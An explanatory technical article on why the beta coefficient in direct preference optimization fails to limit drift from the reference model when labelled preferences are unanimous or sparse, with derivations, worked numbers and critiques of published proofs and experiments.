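# Why beta stops regularizing direct preference optimization when preferences are certain or sparse

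## What is beta supposed to do in direct preference optimization?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, offered the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to score well. DPO took some months to catch on. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, dates its wider adoption to the autumn of 2023, when people had worked out suitable data and settings and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 came out. Larger projects then used DPO too, including Llama 3 and OLMo (Fisch, Zayats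 and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*).

DPO takes a coefficient called beta (β, or τ in some papers) from RLHF, where it controls how heavily training penalizes moving away from the starting model. Beta is usually described the same way in DPO, but whether it has that effect depends on the data. This is because beta starts the derivation of the DPO loss as the weight on a penalty and ends up as a scaling factor on log-probability ratios.

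### The objective behind DPO

A language model is a *policy*, written π, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on good example answers. In the standard recipe, the reference policy produces two answers to each prompt and a human labeller picks one. The preferred answer is written y_w and the rejected answer y_l. The formulas omit the prompt because each applies to one prompt at a time.

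To get from labels to something a model can maximise, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden numerical score, its reward r(y), and that only the difference between two rewards affects who wins:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(r(y_1) − r(y_2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the two rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. When the first answer's reward is higher by 1, it wins about 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 3, about 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation depends on this.

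RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π stands for the average over answers drawn from π. The second term is a penalty on distance from the reference policy. Its measure of distance is the *reverse KL divergence*:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

The quantity inside the average is the *log-ratio* of an answer, which is the log of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference policy. A log-ratio of 0 means no change, and a positive one means that the answer has become more likely. The *forward KL divergence*, KL(π_ref ‖ π), swaps the two policies and averages over answers drawn from the reference. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that estimating the reverse KL requires fresh samples from the model in training,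 while samples from the reference policy are enough for the forward KL. The reverse KL grows large when the trained model favours answers that the reference almost never gives, while the forward KL grows large when the trained model stops giving answers that the reference gives often.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising distance from the reference policy. First, the reward model is only accurate near the kind of text it was fitted on, so a policy that moves far from that text can get high scores for bad answers. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since a policy that maximises reward alone would collapse onto a few top-scoring answers. Beta sets the weight of the penalty relative to reward. When beta is very large, the best policy barely differs from the reference. As beta approaches 0, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers that the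 reference can produce.

### From the objective to the loss

The objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes a few lines. Put both terms under one average, so that the policy must maximise E_π[r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation:

minimise E_π[log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β] = E_π[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))].

The last expression looks like a KL divergence between π and the product in the denominator, except that the product does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, and define

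π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The expression to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, so we only need to minimise the KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward.

Here a smaller beta allows a larger change from the reference model, as users expect. Suppose one answer has a reward 1 higher than another. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the better answer rather than the other by e, about 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e^10, about 22,000.

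RLHF reaches for this optimum by trial and error, generating answers and scoring them. DPO avoids that by reading the formula backwards. Take logs and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is hopeless to compute, because it sums over every string the model could write. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. For the two answers in a pair,

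r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β · [log(π*(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π*(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))],

and Z has gone. The bracket is the *log-ratio margin*, h: the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The product of β and an answer's log-ratio is the *implicit reward* of that answer, the score that DPO in effect assigns to it. Nothing is lost by using it in place of an explicit score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, so long as the reference policy gives every answer some probability, any reward function can take this form up to a constant per prompt, and such constants never affect a comparison.

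All that remains is to replace π* with the model in training and to fit it by maximum likelihood, that is, to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The model's implied probability that y_w wins is σ(βh), so the loss on one pair is

−log σ(βh).

DPO averages this over the dataset. Lambert shows that the code takes four lines, which subtract one answer's log-probability from the other's under the trained model, do the same under the reference model, subtract the second result from the first, and pass β times that difference through the log-sigmoid.

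### One pair in numbers

Take a prompt with short answers, so that the probabilities are large enough to read. (For a paragraph of text they would be astronomically small, which is why implementations work with logs.)

| Answer | Probability under reference | Probability under trained model | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Rejected | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

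The reference model made the rejected answer twice as likely as the preferred one. After some training, the preferred answer is three times as likely as the rejected one. The odds in favor of the preferred answer have risen by a factor of 6, so h is the natural log of 6, about 1.79.

At β = 1, the implied probability that the preferred answer wins is σ(1.79), or 6/7, and the loss is 0.154. At β = 0.1, the same model has an implied probability of only σ(0.179), about 0.545, and a loss of 0.608. Before training, the model equals the reference, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.693 for any β. At β = 0.1, this change in the model has therefore lowered the loss by only 0.085. Lowering the loss to 0.154 would require a margin ten times as wide, 17.9, which means changing the odds by a factor of about 60 million.

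If labellers really prefer the first answer six times out of seven, the reward gap is 1.79, and the loss is lowest when βh equals that gap. The margin h is then 1.79 for β = 1 and 17.9 for β = 0.1, so a smaller β permits more drift. Lambert's practical advice is similar: a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small one leaves it free to deviate and perhaps to over-optimise.

### Where the KL penalty went

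Rafailov and colleagues introduce β in the RLHF objective as a parameter "controlling the deviation from the base reference policy". In a comment in their sample code for the DPO loss, they call it the "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty". They set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for an experiment on summarising Reddit posts.

The code comment is a little odd, since the function it appears in computes no KL penalty. The function's inputs are log-probabilities of labelled answers under two models. A KL divergence is an average over every answer a policy could generate, and estimating the reverse KL requires samples from the current model, which DPO never draws during training. The derivation uses the penalty to find the form of the optimal policy, but the penalty does not appear in the resulting loss, where β only multiplies h.

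For the worked pair, a second trained model might give the preferred answer a probability of 0.72 and the rejected answer 0.24. Its ratios to the reference are 36 and 6, so the odds have again moved by a factor of 6. The margin is therefore the same as for the first model, and so is the DPO loss on this pair at every β. But if each model leaves the proportions among all other answers unchanged, the first has a reverse KL from the reference of about 0.019 and the second about 2.88, more than 150 times as much. The RLHF objective would penalize the second model much more heavily.

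The usual RLHF implementation subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward of each answer the model generates. Lambert contrasts this per-sample penalty with what he calls the static KL of DPO, where the dataset and the chosen β determine the final distance from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues had to measure KL separately. In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, they trained DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, treating it as a setting for how conservative the policy should be, and estimated the reverse KL on test prompts every 100 steps. DPO achieved more reward at a given KL than the reinforcement-learning baseline. This is decent evidence that DPO can produce good trade-offs between reward and distance, but it doesn't show which part of the training set-up is responsible.

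Writers on DPO differ in how much importance they give to the missing KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states the common view that the KL constraint is "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes two roles for β, as the coefficient on the KL penalty and as the scale of the margin, and adds that in practice people tune it for stability and strength of alignment. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, find "subtle differences" between the regularization that offline losses such as DPO provide and the KL penalty that RLHF intends. Fisch and colleagues refer more bluntly to the "supposed regularization term β".

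The common view that β regularizes implicitly is partly right. The loss contains no penalty, but its minimum can coincide with the maximum of the penalised objective, and β then determines how far the fully trained model ends up from the reference. However, this regularization depends on where the minimum is, which in turn depends on the data.

### When the two optima agree

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the RLHF objective and the DPO loss have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds for the true preference probabilities. That condition excludes some plausible preferences, such as cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The result also concerns the population version of the loss, which weights the two possible outcomes of every comparison by their true probabilities,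 whereas a real dataset contains only the recorded judgments.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. A neural network that shares its parameters across all prompts may be unable to match π* exactly. If so, the fact that the ideal optima are equal does not determine where training would end, even if it ran to completion.

DPO also depends on which answers the data cover. A comparison between two answers determines the difference between their rewards but gives no information about an answer that never appears in a pair. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the optimal policy. Global coverage means that, for some fixed constant C, no policy gives any answer more than C times the probability that the reference gives it. They assume that the answers in the data come from the reference. Online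 RLHF needs only a weaker version, which applies to policies within a limited KL distance of the reference, because it controls that distance directly. When DPO's data have gaps in coverage, there are answers that β does not constrain.

Finally, the rewards must be finite. Song and colleagues assume that every reward lies between −R and R for some number R, and they note that a preference whose outcome is certain would violate this assumption. The margin settles at the reward gap divided by β, so β can affect where it settles only if the gap is finite. When one answer always wins a pair, the Bradley–Terry model requires σ(βh) to equal 1, which no finite h can satisfy at any β.

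## What happens to the optimum when one answer always wins?

Suppose that labellers prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that training sees the two outcomes in exactly those proportions. Write h for the log-ratio margin of A over B. When the label favours A, the loss is −log σ(βh). When it favours B, the margin changes sign and the loss is −log σ(−βh). The expected loss on the pair is therefore

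L(h) = −p · log σ(βh) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βh).

The slope of this function is β · (σ(βh) − p). It is negative while the model's implied probability that A wins is below p, and positive once that probability is above p. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the loss thus has a single minimum, where σ(βh) = p. Solving for h gives

h* = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p)).

The logarithm is the *log-odds* of the preference, and β only divides it. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) write the same result in terms of odds in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. The optimal policy's odds of giving A rather than B equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

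| p | h* at β = 1 | Odds factor at β = 1 | h* at β = 0.1 | Odds factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 | 13.9 | 4^10, about 1 million |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 46.0 | 99^10, about 9 × 10^19 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 999 | 69.1 | 999^10, about 10^30 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The right-hand columns use β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO paper. With this β, a four-to-one preference for A multiplies the odds of A over B by about a million. If the reference policy gave B a thousand times as often as A, the optimal policy would give A about a thousand times as often as B. This large change is also the optimum of the RLHF objective at β = 0.1, and raising β to 1 reduces the factor to 4.

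In the last row, raising β does not make the optimum finite. At p = 1 the second term of the expected loss disappears and leaves log(1 + e^(−βh)), which keeps falling towards 0 as h rises but never reaches it. The loss therefore has no minimum, and "an infinite optimum" is shorthand for this. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the log-odds minimise the expected logistic loss, and adopts the shorthand by setting the log-odds to +∞ when p = 1 as a convention. It later assumes that no preference is certain, because measuring how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits requires finite log-odds.

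A scaling rule in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows why a larger β can't help here. Multiplying β by some factor and dividing the margin by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss curve at β = 10 is the curve at β = 1 squeezed horizontally by a factor of ten. Squeezing moves any minimum closer to zero, but when one answer always wins, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no minimum to move.

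### Preferences that are almost certain

For any p short of 1, β keeps its proportional effect. Doubling β halves h*, and this is as true at p = 0.999999 as at p = 0.8. What grows is the β that a developer needs in order to hold the margin below a fixed limit. Keeping h* at or below a limit H requires

β ≥ log(p / (1 − p)) / H.

Suppose a developer will accept at most a hundredfold change in the odds, so that H is log 100, or about 4.61. The smallest β that keeps the change within this limit is then 0.30 for p = 0.8, just under 1 for p = 0.99, 1.5 for p = 0.999 and 3 for p = 0.999999. Each further 9 in p adds only about 0.5 to this minimum, but the minimum grows without bound as p approaches 1, so no single β is large enough for every p below 1.

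Azar and colleagues write that the regularization gets "weaker and weaker" as preferences become more deterministic. This is right about how far the policy ends up from the reference, but h* still changes with β, even though the change becomes invisible in the text the model produces. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B, equally likely under the reference policy, and let p be 0.99. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives B with a probability of about 10^(−20). Doubling β halves the margin and raises that probability to about 10^(−10). Both probabilities are too small for anyone to tell the two policies apart by sampling from them.

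### The two-answer example

Azar and colleagues make the case for p = 1 through the reward. If A always beats B, the Bradley–Terry model requires the reward gap r(A) − r(B) to go to infinity. Under the optimal policy, the ratio of B's probability to A's is

π*(B) / π*(A) = (π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)) · exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / β).

As the gap goes to infinity, the exponential goes to 0 for every β, so B's probability also goes to 0. Fisch and colleagues repeat the argument and reach the same conclusion for any finite β.

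To show how far this can take a policy from its reference, Azar and colleagues use a case with two answers and a uniform reference policy, which gives each answer half the time. When A always wins, DPO converges to a policy that gives only A, even at a very large β, where one would expect the policy to stay close to uniform. The formula for h* fills in the cases around theirs. With a uniform reference, the optimal probability of A is σ(h*), which comes to:

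| p | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.503 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.613 | 0.511 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.666 | 0.517 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 100, the optimal probability of A stays near 0.5 for almost every p below 1 and reaches 1 when p equals 1. The change is continuous, but an optimal probability of 0.99 would require p to be within about 10^(−200) of 1. The order of the limits therefore matters. The optimal policy approaches the reference as β grows with p fixed below 1, but becomes deterministic as p goes to 1 with β fixed.

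Azar and colleagues extend the argument from true preference probabilities of exactly 1 to pairs with only a few recorded judgments, which can be unanimous even when the population is not. Without this extension, the argument might not matter much, because a large population of labellers will usually include someone who disagrees or clicks the wrong button.

### Why a heavier penalty does not balance the reward

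No β, however large, can outweigh every possible reward in the RLHF objective, because the reverse KL that β multiplies has a maximum. Over a finite set of answers, this maximum is log(1/π_ref(y)), where y is the answer least likely under the reference policy. In the two-answer example it is log 2, about 0.693, which a policy reaches by always giving the same answer.

The penalty is therefore at most 0.693β. Moving from the uniform reference policy to one that always gives A raises the average reward by half the reward gap, so always giving A beats staying at the reference once the gap exceeds about 1.39β. At β = 100, a gap of 139 is enough, and an infinite gap is enough at every β.

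With a finite gap, the best policy lies between these two extremes. Shifting a little more probability from B to A raises the reward by the gap for each unit of probability shifted. It also raises the penalty by β · log(π(A)/π(B)) per unit, which grows without limit as B becomes rare. The best policy is where these two rates are equal, so B always keeps some probability. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) lists this among the general properties of policies that are optimal under a KL penalty. Such policies can give every answer that the reference can give, and the ratio between the two policies is bounded. With an infinite gap, the penalty rate can never equal the reward rate, so the best policy gives B no probability.

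The RLHF objective can't reliably rank policies when rewards are infinite. If A's reward is +∞, every policy that ever gives A has an infinite average reward, including the reference policy, so the objective can't separate them. If instead A's reward is 0 and B's is −∞, every policy that ever gives B scores −∞, and only the policy that always gives A has a finite score, −0.693β. The reward gap is the same in both versions, but only the second selects the deterministic policy. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues extend their proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum to preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry model. There they explicitly assume that the reward-fitting loss has a minimiser, to exclude infinite rewards. For RLHF, the claim about p = 1 is therefore best read as a claim about the limit as p approaches 1. No limit is needed for the DPO loss, which is well defined at p = 1 and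 keeps falling.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found another way a KL penalty can fail when rewards are unbounded. They study rewards that are heavy-tailed under the starting model, meaning that the probability of extremely high scores falls off slowly. A policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward by making those outputs slightly more frequent, while its KL divergence from the starting model stays close to 0. In the two-answer example, the divergence rises to its maximum instead. Both failures require an unbounded reward, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents theirs.

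### Which quantities become infinite

As p goes to 1 at a fixed β, the reward gap and the margin h* both go to infinity. So does the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's answers. In the two-answer example, half of those answers are B, and each contributes log(π_ref(B)/π(B)), which grows without bound as π(B) goes to 0.

The reverse KL stays finite because it averages over the trained model's answers. An answer the trained model never gives has no weight in that average, even if the reference model gives it often.

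At β = 1, the reverse KL (0.19) and the forward KL (0.22) are close when p = 0.8. When p = 0.999, the reverse KL is 0.69 and the forward KL is 2.76. When p = 1, the reverse KL is log 2 and the forward KL is infinite.

A language model has far more than two possible answers, so its reverse KL at an infinite margin can be small or large while remaining finite. In the worked pair of the previous section, the reference policy gave the rejected answer a probability of 0.04. A policy that drops this answer and scales up all the others in proportion has an infinite margin on the pair, but its reverse KL is only −log 0.96, or about 0.04. A policy that always gives one winning answer whose reference probability was 10^(−50) has a reverse KL of about 115.

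The reverse KL is guaranteed to be finite only if the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Song and colleagues prove that policies trained with offline methods such as DPO can have an infinite reverse KL when the reference covers the answers only partially. A standard language model gives every string some probability, so if length is capped, the maximum reverse KL is finite, though it may be very large.

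### When other comparisons keep the margin finite

When several answers to a prompt appear in different pairs, their margins depend on one another. DPO represents each preference as a difference between two scores, so the predicted log-odds around any cycle of three answers must sum to zero. Wills and colleagues build their analysis on this constraint.

Other comparisons can keep the margin finite on a pair that one answer always wins. Suppose that A always beats B, but B sometimes beats C and C sometimes beats A. An infinite margin between A and B would require an infinite margin between A and C or between C and B. The loss on that comparison would then be infinite, because the lower-scored answer sometimes wins. So the optimum is finite, and β scales it as usual.

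Suppose preferences form a cycle in which A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. If all three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when every margin is 0. The optimal policy then keeps the same odds among the three answers as the reference policy, at every β.

Neither situation is possible under the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, if A is certain to beat B, then for any third answer C, either A is certain to beat C or C is certain to beat B. Azar and colleagues assume this model, so these cases don't refute their argument, but they do show that whether a one-sided pair implies an infinite margin can depend on the rest of the data.

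### Is the log-odds transform at fault?

Azar and colleagues attribute the problem to how DPO and RLHF convert preference probabilities into rewards. They define a general objective in which an answer's reward is the average of Ψ(p) over the answers it might be compared with, where p is its probability of winning each comparison and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. As before, the objective also includes a KL penalty with weight β. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

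The log-odds function is fairly flat in the middle and very steep at the ends. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91, so changing the outcome of nine comparisons in a thousand adds as much reward as changing about 410. Raising p from 0.999 to 1 changes one comparison in a thousand and adds an infinite amount to the reward. If Ψ is bounded, the reward gap stays finite at p = 1 and the penalty can balance it. Azar and colleagues use the simplest bounded choice, p itself, and the policy in the two-answer example then returns to uniform as β grows.

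They attribute the overfitting to both this unbounded function and the lack of a separately trained reward model. In practice, such a model would learn finite rewards, even though it would take an infinite reward to minimize the loss.

Their example with four answers is less convincing. The first answer beats the second with probability 0.99 but beats each of the other two only a quarter of the time, while the fourth beats every rival three times in four. They report that DPO favours the first answer at β = 0.1 and attribute this to the 0.99. The 0.99 does have an outsized effect, since the first answer's average log-odds are 0.60, well above zero, although it wins slightly less than half of its comparisons. But the fourth answer's average is higher, at 0.82. An exact fit of the DPO loss, with all pairs equally common, also gives the fourth answer the highest score, because the fitted scores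 then rank answers by average win rate. The reported choice probably came from something else in the experiment, perhaps the way it sampled comparisons.

Whether the steepness is a defect depends on what a preference probability measures. If a win rate of 0.999 reflects a much larger difference in quality than 0.99 does, the log-odds transform is appropriate. But labellers can also agree about something trivial. If two answers differ only in a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will pick the one without it, and the Bradley–Terry model converts that agreement into an enormous difference in reward. I think this is the better reason to distrust the transform near 1, and it applies to RLHF as much as to DPO.

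*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) instead blames the KL penalty. It argues that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting to the reward, which introduces high bias, and that a variant based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between policies, avoids over-optimisation with a much smaller β. The chi-squared divergence can't balance an infinite reward gap either, because it has a finite maximum over a finite set of answers if the reference gives each of them some probability, though it may well be the right remedy for errors in a finite reward. The forward KL does become infinite when an answer's probability reaches 0, but it doesn't keep the answer's probability above 0 when the gap is infinite. In the two-answer example, a forward KL penalty leaves B with a probability of roughly β divided by twice the reward gap. This goes to 0 as the gap goes to infinity,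 although much more slowly than the exponential decline under the reverse KL.

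## Why do a few comparisons act like certainty?

The probability p in the formula for h* describes a population. Azar and colleagues define it as an average over all the people whom one might ask to compare A with B, so p = 0.8 means that four in five would choose A. A preference dataset holds only the choices of the people whom someone did ask. If k people compared the two answers and w of them chose A, their average contribution to the DPO loss is the expected loss from the previous section with w/k in place of p. The fraction w/k is the *empirical preference probability*, and the loss on the pair is lowest at

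h* = (1/β) · log(w / (k − w)).

The true p no longer appears in the target for the margin. When all k people choose A, the denominator is 0 and the target is infinite at every β, just as it would be if nobody in the population preferred B. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 0.8 that is estimated as 1 from a handful of judgments. They expect this to be a substantial problem for language models, which have so many possible prompts and answers that the same pair rarely comes up twice.

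### How often labellers agree by chance

If the judgments are independent, all k of them favour A with probability p^k and all of them favour B with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that they agree is the sum, p^k + (1 − p)^k:

| True p | 1 judgment | 3 judgments | 5 judgments | 10 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
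| 0.95 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

When a pair has only one judgment, the observed preference rate is either 0 or 1, so the target margin is infinite. This is true even when the population splits evenly, in which case chance decides which answer the margin favours. For a pair with p = 0.8, the infinite margin favours the less popular answer one time in five.

Extra judgments get the target's direction right much sooner than they make it finite. Among pairs with p = 0.8 and three judgments each, 52% are unanimous, and only about 1.5% of those favour the less popular answer. The rest have the right direction but an infinite target, when the true target is 1.39/β. Getting the chance of unanimity below 5% takes 14 judgments per pair at p = 0.8, 59 at p = 0.95 and 299 at p = 0.99.

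The target also jumps to infinity rather than approaching it gradually. With k judgments, the largest finite target is log(k − 1)/β, which occurs when there is a single dissenting vote. With ten judgments, a nine-to-one split gives a target of 2.20/β. At β = 0.5, this multiplies the reference policy's odds by 81, which a developer might accept. If the dissenter had agreed with the other nine, no β would give a finite target.

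For any fixed h, the loss on recorded judgments, averaged over all the labels people might have given, equals the expected loss, even with one judgment per pair. Sparse judgments cause problems because training chooses h after the labels are recorded, and chooses it separately for each pair. The damage therefore depends on how freely the model can set one margin without affecting the others. A *tabular policy*, an idealised model with one adjustable parameter for each answer, has the most freedom to do this.

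### Several answers to one prompt

The implicit rewards of a tabular policy can take any finite values, up to a constant per prompt, so minimising the DPO loss over such policies is equivalent to fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to the recorded judgments. β is used only afterwards, to convert the fitted reward r(y) into a policy proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If a best set of finite rewards exists, the margins are the gaps between those rewards divided by β, but β has no effect on whether such a set exists.

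So whether β constrains a tabular policy is a question about paired comparisons, which statisticians answered decades before DPO. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, credits the answer to a 1957 paper by Ford. Suppose the competitors are divided into two groups, in any way. If nobody in one group ever met anybody in the other, the results give no basis for rating the groups against each other. If they did meet and one group won every time, there is no best fit, because raising the reward of everyone in the winning group by the same amount always makes the recorded results between the groups more probable and leaves the predictions within each group unchanged.

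Ford's condition rules out both cases by requiring that, for every possible division into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Hunter proves that the likelihood then has exactly one maximiser.

DPO needs a slightly weaker condition, because groups of responses that were never compared leave their relative rating undetermined but not infinite. A finite fit exists unless the responses can be split into two groups with at least one comparison between them and the same group won every such comparison. Equivalently, whenever A has beaten B, a chain of recorded wins must lead from B back to A. Without such a chain, the target margin for that pair is infinite.

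Suppose labellers preferred A to B twice, B to C once and C to A once. Although A never lost to B, the fit is finite because the preferences form a cycle. The margin of A over B is 0.84/β, so raising β shrinks it, as intended. Without the one judgment for C over A, every margin would diverge.

Return chains are rare in small datasets. Connecting n answers this way takes at least n judgments, and with two answers those judgments must disagree. With three answers and one judgment per pair, a return chain requires the results to form a cycle. If every judgment were a coin flip, that would happen a quarter of the time. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.8, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C with probability 16/17, and the chance of a cycle falls to about 7.5%. A finite fit here requires labellers to contradict the true ordering, so it is less likely when labellers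 are more reliable. If one labeller ranks the answers from best to worst, a finite fit is impossible because a ranking contains no cycles.

Even fairly rich data can fail the condition. Hunter fitted an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which handles rankings of more than two competitors, to the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. The season had 36 races with 43 drivers in each and 87 drivers overall, but four finished last in every race they entered, so Hunter had to remove them before fitting the model to the other 83. He also warns against reading the standard errors as estimates of the true spread, because there is always some chance that a competitor will win or lose every contest and get an infinite estimate. A prompt with a single labelled pair provides much less data, something like a season with one race and two cars.

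### Three answers, three judgments

Azar and colleagues tested DPO on the smallest datasets where these distinctions show up, with three answers, a, b and c, and no prompt. If each pair is judged once, the only possible results, up to renaming the answers, are an ordering (their dataset D1) and a cycle (D2). A third dataset, D3, has a judgment for only one of the three pairs.

| Dataset | Recorded wins | Finite fit? | Policy at the optimum |
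|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | a over b, b over c, a over c | No | Only a, at every β |
| D2 | a over b, b over c, c over a | Yes | The reference policy, at every β |
| D3 as printed | a over b, b over a | Yes | Reference odds between a and b, nothing settled about c |

In D1, a was preferred to both alternatives, and neither was ever preferred to a. All three margins can grow together, and the loss approaches 0 only if they all go to infinity.

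Azar and colleagues trained on D1 with a policy made of three adjustable numbers, which a softmax converts into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. They ran 18,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing nine judgments at random with replacement for each step. They repeated this with ten random seeds at several values of β. At every β, DPO converged to the policy that always gives *a*, with very little variation between seeds.

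No finite run can reach an infinite margin, so the result for the limit rests on the argument about D1 rather than on the experiment. The runs do show that the approach to the limit was quick enough to see within 18,000 steps. Azar and colleagues set D2 aside, although it would have made a good control. Like D1, it has one judgment per pair, so every pair is unanimous, yet its optimum is the reference policy.

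The D3 experiment is about answers that never win. Azar and colleagues claim that DPO sends the probability of such an answer to 0 at any β. If the answer has lost at least one comparison, this follows from Ford's condition, because the answer forms a losing group by itself. Fisch and colleagues make the same point about a chain of three answers in which the first lost to the second and the second to the third. Azar and colleagues consider D3 less disruptive than D1, because it distorts one probability rather than the whole policy, but they think it is much more common, since many answers in a real dataset will appear only once or a few times.

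However, the dataset that they print does not illustrate the claim. It contains one win for a over b and one for b over a, and no judgment that involves c. If h is the margin of a over b, the loss is

−log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh),

which is lowest at h = 0, where a and b have the same odds as under the reference policy. The parameter for c cancels out of h, so its gradient is exactly 0. Nine draws from two judgments can never split evenly, so individual steps do push a and b apart. But they move the two parameters by equal and opposite amounts, the loss pulls them back together, and c's probability stays close to where it began. Azar and colleagues nevertheless report that DPO ignores the reference policy on D3 however large β is.

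The preprint, last revised in November 2023, defines D3 the same way as the 2024 conference version, so a late typesetting error seems unlikely. Azar and colleagues may have run a different dataset from the one they printed, though this is only a guess. A dataset in which a beats b and c beats b, for example, would match the rest of their description, with two recorded judgments, no comparison between a and c, and one answer that never wins. On that dataset, b's probability would go to 0 at every β. The general claim about answers that lose every comparison is sound either way, but D3 as printed shows instead that an answer with no comparisons gets no gradient.

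### One parameter per answer

Fisch and colleagues prove a result for whole datasets. Their Proposition 1 makes two assumptions. No answer appears in more than one pair, and the policy has a separate parameter for every answer. The proposition then states that, for every pair in the data and every β above 0, the ratio

π(y_w) · π_ref(y_l) / (π(y_l) · π_ref(y_w))

goes to infinity at every global minimiser of the DPO loss. The logarithm of this ratio is the margin h. As no finite setting of the parameters attains the minimum, "minimiser" here has to mean a sequence of policies whose loss approaches the lowest possible value.

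The proof takes two steps. Start from the reference policy, raise the parameter of every preferred answer by t and lower the parameter of every rejected answer by t. Because no answer appears twice, these instructions never conflict, and the margin on every pair becomes 2t. With n pairs, the total loss is

n · log(1 + e^(−2βt)),

which goes to 0 as t grows. So the lowest possible value of the loss is 0, whatever β is.

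Now take any sequence of policies whose total loss goes to 0. The loss is a sum of positive terms, so the term for each pair must go to 0 as well. A term log(1 + e^(−βh)) below some small number ε requires

h > (1/β) · log(1 / (e^ε − 1)),

and the right-hand side goes to infinity as ε goes to 0. As before, β affects only how wide the margin is at a given loss.

The proof works whenever the recorded wins contain no cycle, so the assumption that pairs are disjoint is stronger than necessary. D1 violates that assumption, since each of its answers appears in two pairs, but its margins still diverge. Without a cycle, we can number the answers so that every winner has a higher number than the answer it beat. Raising each answer's parameter by t times its number then makes every margin at least t. Comparisons from different prompts can't conflict, because a tabular policy has separate parameters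 for the same text under different prompts. The first assumption therefore holds automatically in a dataset with one pair per prompt and one judgment per pair.

A cycle in the data keeps margins finite only for the pairs in it. If labellers disagreed about one prompt and were unanimous about a thousand others, the margin for the first prompt would settle at a finite value, while the margins for the others would diverge.

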